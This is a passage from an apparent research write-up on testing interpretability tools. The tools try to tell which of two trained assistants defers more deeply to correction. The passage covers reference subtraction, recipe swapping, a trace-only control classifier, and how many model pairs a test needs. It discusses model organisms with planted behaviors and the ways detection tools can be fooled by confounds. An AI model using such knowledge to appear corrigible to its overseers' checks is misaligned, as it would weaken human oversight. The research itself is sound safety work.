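The developer can also subtract one assistant's activations from the other's. This cancels any shift that both trainings produce, but only if the shift is equally strong in both assistants. Suppose training shifts each assistant's activations 10 units towards the subject of correction, and depth adds a 1-unit shift in another direction to the deep assistant. The subtraction leaves only that 1 unit. If the deep assistant's shift towards the subject is 12 units instead, the subtraction also leaves 2 units of that shift, twice the part due to depth.

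As an alternative to subtracting an earlier checkpoint, Szablewski and colleagues subtracted a "sibling", a clean model that had repeated the ordinary DPO stage with the data in a different order. The sibling had no planted behavior, so this was closer to a sham than to a comparison of two organisms. Results from activation oracles and steering were often similar with either reference, but logit-lens results differed widely. A tool's results for the two assistants might therefore also depend on the choice of reference, and a developer should report results for more than one.

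Some differences between the two assistants, such as the length of training or the kind of filler, will be hard to remove. The developer can swap these between the deep and shallow assistants in half of the pairs, provided that each assistant keeps its intended depth. In the example of the 40 pairs, the deep assistant trains longer in 20 and the shallow one trains longer in the other 20.

### A classifier that has only the trace

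Even with these precautions, the two assistants in a pair may differ in a way that nobody thought of. A developer can check for this by training a classifier to pick out the deep assistant without any information about how the assistants behave when corrected. The classifier would receive only activations on random web pages and unrelated chats, the sizes of the weight changes, and the style of answers to ordinary questions. It would train on some pairs, with the deep assistant labeled, and be tested on others. If it succeeds, a depth tool's success on the same pairs isn't evidence that the tool detects depth.

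The simplest version of this check could use Wang and colleagues' activation score and label the assistant with more relevant tokens as the deep one. This version is too weak to rely on because it can miss traces in other layers or other kinds of text. A classifier trained on the activations themselves, like the one that recognized unlearned models, would be more demanding.

A poor score from the classifier is reassuring only if there are enough pairs. If it sorts 10 of 20 correctly, its true accuracy could still plausibly be as high as 70%. If it sorts 50 of 100 correctly, the plausible maximum is about 59%.

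This requirement may be too strict. If deep deference itself produces a constant shift, a classifier that sees only unrelated text could succeed because of depth, and the developer would reject a tool that works. To recover some evidence, the developer could check whether the tool is right about pairs that the classifier gets wrong, or whether the tool's advantage over the classifier grows on text in which somebody withdraws permission. But as long as the classifier does as well as the tool, the developer has no good reason to believe that the tool measures more than the trace.

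A tool can also miss a real difference in depth. In the study of facts in the prompt, the researchers used the Jacobian lens to count how often words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared in a model's activations while it answered. By this measure, the model that took its facts from the prompt resembled the ordinary SDF models, although it gave in more often when a user contradicted it. The developer therefore needs to show that the tool succeeds on pairs where the classifier fails.

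### How many pairs are enough

A tool that guesses has an even chance of picking the deep assistant in each pair. The probability that it gets at least 15 of 20 right is the number of ways to get 15 or more right divided by the number of possible outcomes:

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.02.

The probability of getting at least 14 of 20 pairs right by guessing is about 0.06. By the usual threshold of 0.05, at least 15 correct pairs would be needed as evidence that the tool does better than guessing.

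Twenty pairs are enough to recognize a good tool but not a mediocre one. A tool with a true accuracy of 80% has about an 80% chance of getting 15 or more right. At 70% accuracy, the chance is only about 42%, and the developer would need nearly 40 pairs to have an 80% chance of recognizing the tool.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. Each pair should have its own training runs and, ideally, newly generated chats with different tasks and stock phrases. Several checkpoints from the same two runs still count as one pair. Independence doesn't protect against a difference that all the pairs share, so the developer also needs the swapped recipes and the trace-only classifier.

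Running a tool on many prompts doesn't create more pairs either. If the deep assistant in one pair happens to write longer sentences, a tool that responds to sentence length may pick it out on all of 500 prompts, yet a guess would have had an even chance of being right about that pair. With n pairs and m prompts per pair, the number of independent results is roughly

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between results on the same pair. For 20 pairs, 50 prompts and a correlation of 0.9, the tool produces 1,000 results that are worth about 22 independent ones.
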